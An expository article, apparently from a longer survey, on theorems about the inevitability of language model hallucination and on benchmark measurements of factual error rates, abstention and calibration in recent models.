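The last factor is the best result that any model of the given type could achieve. One example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", which would be the same if the sentence started with "He". It can't do better than chance at judging whether "her mind" or "his mind" is right, so its lowest misclassification rate is 1/2. With two choices, its error rate is also at least 1/2, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limit.

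### If a fifth of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the general bound into one that needs only a count. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that give the only answer in the data to a question. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With *s* = 0.2, a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 0.19. With a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08, so the rule of thumb works only for large data sets.

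This result predicts errors about people whose birthdays never appear, like Orla Venstrand, not about people whose birthdays appear once. A model could memorize every birthday that appears once, and the best algorithm in the proof does. Those birthdays only provide an estimate of how many people's birthdays never appear, just as the birdwatcher used the species she had seen once to estimate how many she had missed.

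The 20% is also a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a billion mentions of birthdays consist of 800 million about 8 million well-known people and 200 million about people mentioned once each. Then *s* is 0.2, although 96% of the people appear only once. The error rate in the theorem also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask mainly about celebrities will see fewer errors than the bound suggests, and a local historian will see more.

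The bound can't be much improved either. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to *s*. It memorizes every answer in the data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" only as often as the source text does, even though it lacks the answer, and otherwise guesses.

### Whether giving up calibration is enough

Both statistical bounds contain a term for miscalibration, which suggests that a badly calibrated model might avoid hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration alone isn't enough. They use Kalai and Vempala's framework, in which a statement is a hallucination if the source of the training text would never produce it. They define "innovation" as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data.

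A model that hallucinates must produce statements that are not in its training data, because all the training data are true by assumption. With high probability, a model that produces new statements also hallucinates. Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones. Since no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If 10% of a model's output consists of new statements, almost all of that 10% will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

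One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training set grows. With the numbers above, it would no longer rule out a hallucination rate of zero once the training set reached about a million documents. That left open whether a large enough training set could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the size of the training set, so more data can't eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

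The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can write a correct sum that nobody has written before. The theorem therefore applies to random facts such as birthdays and lunches. It doesn't show that, on every subject, a model must either repeat its training data or make things up.

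These statistical proofs also don't assume that a model's memory is limited. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory gives a separate reason for errors about random facts.

### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different method. In their formal world, every input has exactly one correct output, given by a function *f*. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s for at least one input. They assume that the model is a computer program that always stops and returns something, and that it learns *f* from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. Their conclusion holds regardless of the model's design or the amount of training data.

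The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions, and every answer is a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 5 | **5** | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 6 | **6** |
| Correct answer, *f* | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold, gives *f*. Model A answered 4 to question 1, so the correct answer is 5. Model B answered 5 to question 2, so the correct answer is 6. Model C answered 6 to question 3, so the correct answer is 7. Each model is now wrong about one question and right about the other two.

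The full proof uses an endless table, with a column for every possible input and a row for every model at every stage of its training. The models have to belong to a list that a program could generate. One such list contains every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this list includes all current language models. Every row crosses the diagonal somewhere, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input.

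A small change to the correct answers makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to each question now has to differ from every model's answer down to the diagonal, not just from the number on the diagonal. Adding 1 to the largest of those answers is enough. In the small table, the correct answers become 5, 7 and 8. Model A is then wrong about all three questions, and model B is wrong about questions 2 and 3. In the endless table, every model is wrong about all but a finite number of questions.

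Xu and colleagues conclude that no model used as a general problem solver can be free of hallucination. They add that a model can't eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers, because the proof also covers models that include their own checkers.

### A truth made to order

The obvious objection is that the truth in this proof is artificial. The answer to question 1 is 5 only because model A answered 4. The function *f* is also computable, so some program gets every answer right, such as one that answers 5, 6 and 7 in the small table. If that program were added to the list, it would get the new *f* wrong, but its answers to the old questions would still be correct. The theorem therefore shows that no program is right in every possible world, which doesn't imply that every program is wrong in the actual one.

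Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because the formal world is part of the real one. This step requires real tasks that are too hard for the models, and they list several. One is to write out every string of a given length using two letters. At length 30 there are over a billion strings, and each additional letter doubles the number, so any model whose running time grows more slowly than that will eventually fail. This limit is real, but people have it too, and a sensible assistant would decline the task or write a short program for it.

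Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that draws on a database, a search engine or a calculator, because it gets information about *f* from something other than training examples. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. (Strictly, their definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with *f*, but they exempt refusals in their discussion.)

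The paper also acknowledges that the proof doesn't explain hallucinations on problems that a model has the computing power to solve. Most errors that users complain about are of this kind. For example, looking up a clerk's birthday in a register takes almost no computation, but a model without the register invents the date because it lacks the information.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

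Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but question its practical importance. They strengthen it by proving that there is a single standard of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. (No program can compute that standard, because a program that did would never fail on it.) In their version, a question can have many acceptable answers, and a model hallucinates if its answer isn't one of them. If a mathematical question has no provable yes-or-no answer, saying so can be acceptable.

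A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose that half of the questions users ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, an eighth are three, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters, but together they make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask. A model that failed on all of them and no others would give a wrong answer less than once per million questions, on average.

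Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are. They assume that the training examples contain only acceptable answers and that users' questions come from the same source as the examples. The proof relies on an algorithm they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores the question-answer pairs it has seen and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough examples, it will have seen nearly every question users are likely to ask.

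Nobody could train a useful assistant this way. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the memorizer needs an example of each. Suzuki and colleagues say that the required data can be huge and that they don't recommend the algorithm. They use it to show that when hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the training method explains it, not the diagonal argument. That conclusion is sound, but it gives no reason to expect developers will ever have enough data.

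The result is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's birthday bound, which applies to a given training set and depends on how much of the source is missing from it. The Rote Memorizer succeeds only when almost nothing is missing, and by then few facts appear just once in the training set.

### What abstention costs in mathematics

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) works out how many good answers to formal yes-or-no questions a model has to give up if it abstains to prevent errors. A system may abstain, and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as a hallucination.

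The standard axioms of arithmetic prove some statements about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, refute others and leave the rest undecided. Logicians proved decades ago that no program can always stop, answer "yes" to every statement the axioms prove and answer "no" to every statement they refute, even if any response to the undecided statements is allowed. So a program that always stops and is never wrong must sometimes abstain on a statement that has a proof or a refutation.

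Without the requirement to stop, a program could search through all possible proofs and answer only when it finds a proof or a refutation. It would never be wrong and would eventually settle every statement the axioms settle. But it would run forever on the others, and a user still waiting couldn't tell which kind of statement it was working on.

The theorem does not apply to some areas of mathematics. For example, a program can in principle decide every statement that uses addition but not multiplication. However, Xu and colleagues list this among the tasks that would take any current language model too long, because in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially. Imamura notes that the theorem concerns worst cases and gives no estimate of how often deployed models hallucinate.

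### Validity against breadth

Researchers have also studied whether a generator can learn to avoid errors from correct examples alone. Das and Srivastava summarize the setting that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language here means any set of strings, such as all the true statements on some subject. The generator sees examples from an unknown language one at a time, but nobody tells it when its output is wrong. A hallucination is a string outside the language.

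In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that a learner that sees only examples from a language can't in general work out which language it is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless proved that a generator can reach a point after which it produces new strings that all belong to the language. This is a possibility result, since the generator eventually stops hallucinating without merely repeating its examples.

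The drawback is that the generator produces a narrower range of output. Suppose the examples so far are 12, 24 and 36, and the language consists of all the multiples of some number. A cautious generator continues with 48 and 60, which are correct for every number that fits the examples. It leaves out 18, which is correct if the number is 6 but not if it is 4. If the number is 6, the generator makes no errors but misses half the language. In this simple case, further examples would eventually identify the number, but in richer families of languages they may never identify the language.

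Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied this trade-off in 2025. Kalai and colleagues summarize the work in this field as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A narrower range is less of a problem for an assistant than for a base model, because an assistant's users want correct answers more than every possible correct sentence.

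In 2025, Amin Karbasi and colleagues applied the same framework to automated detection and proved that detecting hallucinations is as hard as identifying the language. So for most families of languages, a detector trained only on correct statements can't reliably detect them. If the detector is also trained on statements that experts have labeled as false, detection becomes possible in principle for any family whose languages can be put in a list. This supports the usual practice of training truth probes on both true and false statements. But the theorem guarantees success only after enough examples, without specifying how many, so it can't be used to predict how well a probe will handle errors such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

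### What each proof counts as correct

Each of these proofs compares a model's output with a reference, as relational definitions of hallucination do, and some possible outputs pass the comparison.

| Proof | Hallucination | Output that passes | A way to avoid the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | a false factoid | true factoids, and text with no factoid | give up calibration and repeat only known facts |
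| Kalai and colleagues | a plausible falsehood | true statements and "I don't know" | abstain when the answer isn't in the data |
| Das and Srivastava | a statement the source would never produce | any statement the source could produce | produce nothing outside the training data |
| Xu and colleagues | an output that differs from *f* | the output that *f* gives | refuse to answer, or use outside tools |
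| Imamura | a wrong "yes" or "no" | a right "yes" or "no" | abstain on some questions that have answers |
| Generation in the limit | a string outside the language | any string in the language | produce only part of the language |

Under the all-hallucination thesis, a hallucination rate of 100% follows from the definition, so proving it would take no statistical or diagonal argument. Some of the theorems would also be false if they used "hallucination" in that sense. Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model can have a hallucination rate as low as about the share of facts that appear once, which is impossible if its true statements also count as hallucinations. Someone who cites these proofs in support of the thesis is using "hallucination" in two senses.

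A defender could draw more limited support from the statistical proofs, which assume that a model can't distinguish an unseen fact from an unseen falsehood. This assumption resembles the critics' premise that nothing in the model checks a sentence against the world, but it covers only arbitrary facts that are missing from the training data. When a fact is in the data, the calibrated algorithm that Kalai and colleagues describe answers correctly whenever it doesn't abstain.

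The proofs also don't support the claim that one process produces both true and false statements. The bound by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on next-word prediction, so it would also apply to a machine that produced true statements by one mechanism and false ones by another, as long as its output matched the source text closely enough.

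## How far hallucination has been reduced and whether it can reach zero

These theorems don't estimate how often a current assistant is wrong, so developers and outside testers measure it by asking models many questions and scoring the answers. When one test of hard factual questions appeared in November 2025, most of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. In October 2026, the top-scoring model on a revised version gave about thirteen right answers for every wrong one, but it left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

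### Counting right, wrong and missing answers

The test is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, v1.1, as 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't use search or other tools. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower a model's score.

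Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, not among all questions. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, even though it makes no new errors.

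The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is more useful, and simple arithmetic recovers it from the published figures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model, and a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *a* is its accuracy, then

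a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

This makes *a* about 0.59, and about 5% of its answers were wrong.

Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A sister model, Gemini 4 Argon, has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is at most 46, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right.

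These rates say little about everyday use, in which people ask many easier questions and assistants can often search.

### Fewer errors without more knowledge

On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini but also gave slightly fewer right answers. Two larger models showed the same pattern on the original version of AA-Omniscience, where the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In spring 2026 Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a net score of 33. It put Gemini's accuracy at 55%, which means Gemini answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.5.

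| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | v1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | v1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

(The figures are rounded, so a row may not add up to exactly 100%.)

Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer to 43 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 45. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 37 of its 43, while Gemini did so for only 22 of its 45. If GPT-5.5 had given wrong answers at Gemini's rate on its 43 questions, its errors would have fallen from 37 to 21 without any added knowledge. In practice it would also have declined some questions that it gets right, because it can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong.

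Google's models improved in a similar way. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in late 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro led the test with a score of 13, and that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 20 points higher with almost the same accuracy (55%, down from 56%), so nearly all of the gain must have come from fewer wrong answers.

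Later gains came partly from models knowing more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that by September 2026 the best score on the original version (v1) was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, and the highest accuracy had risen from 57% to 67%. Scores on v1 and v1.1 aren't comparable, because v1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it answers few questions correctly. The lowest rate on the same September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name. In November 2025, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model as small as MiniCPM5-1B can store few facts, so it presumably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question.

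### What developers report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers three sets of factual questions that the models answered without search. Two are AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA Verified, a successor to SimpleQA. The third, 100Q-Hard, is Anthropic's own set of difficult, human-written questions. Mythos Preview got 60.1% of those right and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right.

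Error rates can also go back up in a newer model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Developers can apparently adjust a model in either direction, toward answering more questions or toward making fewer errors.

*GPT 5.5*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 tests for hallucination on real conversations that users had flagged. These conversations are closer than exam questions to what people ask. But users flag answers that look wrong, so a rate from this sample overstates how often the model errs in general and leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

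### Worlds in which every fact is known

Factual quizzes test both whether a model has learned a fact and whether it can recognize that it hasn't. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) largely remove the need to have learned the facts by giving the model the evidence. They apply their unified definition of hallucination to three small worlds in which a program can determine what is true: maps of rooms and objects, chess positions, and logs of software work in a Linux terminal. The model reads a description and answers questions about it, with 839 questions about maps, 350 about chess and 529 about terminal logs.

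The right answer to some questions is "can't determine". The paper doesn't report abstentions separately, and its accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 100%, so a model that declines a question it could have answered is counted as hallucinating. This is stricter than the definition of hallucination, because "I can't tell" makes no false claim about the world.

GPT-5.5 did best overall in all three worlds when it could reason before answering. These are its error rates on four kinds of question. (A fifth kind combines several sources of evidence.)

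| What the question requires | Maps | Chess | Terminal logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what the description shows | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Remembering earlier states | 5.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Working out causes and effects | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Recognizing that evidence is missing | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| All questions | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |

The terminal results are the most realistic, because the logs come from an agent's attempts at real software tasks and run to tens of thousands of characters. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.5 made 31 errors there, 24 of which were definite answers to questions that couldn't be answered from the log. It almost never misread the log. Other models did worse on the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 39.4% wrong, and the open model Kimi K2.6 got 73.1% wrong.

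Reasoning reduces some errors but can increase others. In chess, it cut GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. On the maps, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's errors about causes and effects from 20.1% to 25.2%. On terminal questions with missing evidence, GPT-5.5 did worse at three of the four reasoning levels tested than with no reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning interferes with the ability to abstain.

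Some of these failures count as hallucinations only on a broad definition. A model that wrongly predicts which rooms a flood will reach has made a reasoning error. Fan and colleagues exclude "1+1=3", so they would probably exclude this error too. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the Gemini 4 models, so its rates may not apply to the newest systems.

### What search and checking change

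In the test by Fan and colleagues, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's share of failed claims, but about 30% still failed.

HalluWorld helps explain why models make errors even when they have the evidence. Other text near the evidence can mislead them. Liu and colleagues gave models a chess board along with a one-line summary of the position that swapped two pieces. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, although it still had the correct board. Accurate text can also increase errors. On one type of map, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was 28.4% without a notice board that explained the rules and 42.0% with one.

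A model can also give an answer that contradicts its search results. In their paper on definitions, Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Freedonia, which presupposes that it has one. The search returns an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model replies that the capital is Freedstadt.

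A model's error rate may depend most on what it does when the search finds nothing. Suppose a search tool finds the right document for 80 questions out of 100, and the model misreads 1% of those documents. That causes 0.8 errors. If the model also answers 23% of the other 20 questions, all of them wrongly, that adds 4.6 errors. About 85% of its errors then come from the 20 questions for which it had no evidence. A better search engine would reduce the number of such questions, but it couldn't find a birthday that nobody recorded. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis of errors applies to models with search for the same reason that it applies to models without it.

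Checking happens after the model has written an answer. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on Gemini 3 Pro removed about one right answer for every two wrong ones. This check can't catch an error that the model repeats, but comparing the answer with a document can, if the document is correct and addresses the claim.

Testers have begun to treat hallucinations as disqualifying. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which AI agents write legal documents from case files, Artificial Analysis now checks each document against its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

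### What zero would mean

The three positions differ on what the Gemini 4 Carbon result measures, and therefore on what it would take to reduce it to zero.

| Definition of hallucination | Carbon's rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Can it reach zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a model writes | 100% | no, unless the model writes nothing |
| A claim that fails against the stored answer | about 5% | yes, if the system abstains or quotes often enough |
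| A claim stated as fact when the model is unsure | unknown; lucky guesses count and confident errors don't | yes, but some falsehoods would remain |

If all language model output is hallucination, then GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hallucinated on every question, including those they declined to answer. Only the share of output that is false can be reduced, and the thesis does not rule out reducing it to zero.

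Someone who holds the thesis can reasonably reply that models produce a smaller share of false output than before but still generate it the same way. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fits this reply well. A developer can reduce errors just by making the tokens of a refusal more probable, and Mythos 5.1 shows that a later model can drift back. The reply is less convincing for a system that searches, compares its draft with a document and withholds what fails. The system still samples each token the same way, but it now includes a step that the critics said was missing. Karpathy would call this progress on the assistant's hallucination problem, which he always thought was fixable.

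The reply also means that error rates can't support the thesis, since no rate, high or low, could count against it. A critic who cites Fable 5.1's 22% as proof that models only hallucinate would have to treat Carbon's 5% as proof too.

Under a relational definition, a system can easily reach a hallucination rate of zero by never answering, but reaching zero while remaining useful is hard. AA-Omniscience doesn't penalize abstaining, so a program that answered every question with "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. In November 2025, that score would have matched or beaten 36 of the 40 models tested. On HalluWorld's terminal questions, the same program would have an error rate of about 80%, because only about a fifth of the questions have no definite answer and the test counts "I don't know" as an error on the rest.

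A system that only quotes from a supplied document is more useful. An exact quotation can't contradict the document, but it can still be false about the world, because the system repeats the document's errors. If a staff list had the wrong birthday for the clerk, the system would give a false answer with an accurate citation. A system limited to quotation also can't summarize, translate or combine information from two documents, which is much of what people want from an assistant.

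A model can also reach zero hallucination by being vague. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The vaguer answer is far more likely to be true, and "on some day of the year" is certain to be. Hedging can have the same effect. Under the unified definition, an evaluator can't mark "X is likely true" as false unless the model attaches a number, as in "70% likely". A model could therefore avoid hallucination by that standard if it put "probably" in front of everything, without any gain in knowledge.

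A system that makes no errors on a test may still have a true error rate above zero. If a model made no errors on 3,000 questions, its true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. At a million answers a day, that rate would produce 1,000 false ones. When a language model does the grading, as on AA-Omniscience, a few grading mistakes could hide an error rate that small or make a perfect model appear to have one.

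On the guessing view, how far hallucination can be reduced depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model is 98% confident in its answers to 50 questions, 80% confident on 20 and 20% confident on 30, and is right at those rates.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| Answer if more than 50% confident | 65 | 5 | 30 |
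| Answer if more than 90% confident | 49 | 1 | 50 |

Declining the 30 questions with the lowest model confidence removes 24 errors and loses 6 right answers. Declining the next 20 removes 4 errors and loses 16 right answers. Removing the last error would mean declining every question, because no answer has complete confidence. A user who could accept one error in 50 answers would stop after these 50 refusals. If hallucination is defined as answering below a stated confidence threshold, the rate would already be zero at that point.

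The figures get worse if 5 of the 50 answers in the top group are popular myths given the same confidence as the rest. Even the strictest rule then yields 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Someone who defines hallucination only as guessing could say that this model never hallucinates, but a biographer who relied on it would still print five false statements. To remove these errors, developers would have to correct what the model has learned or check its answers against an outside source.
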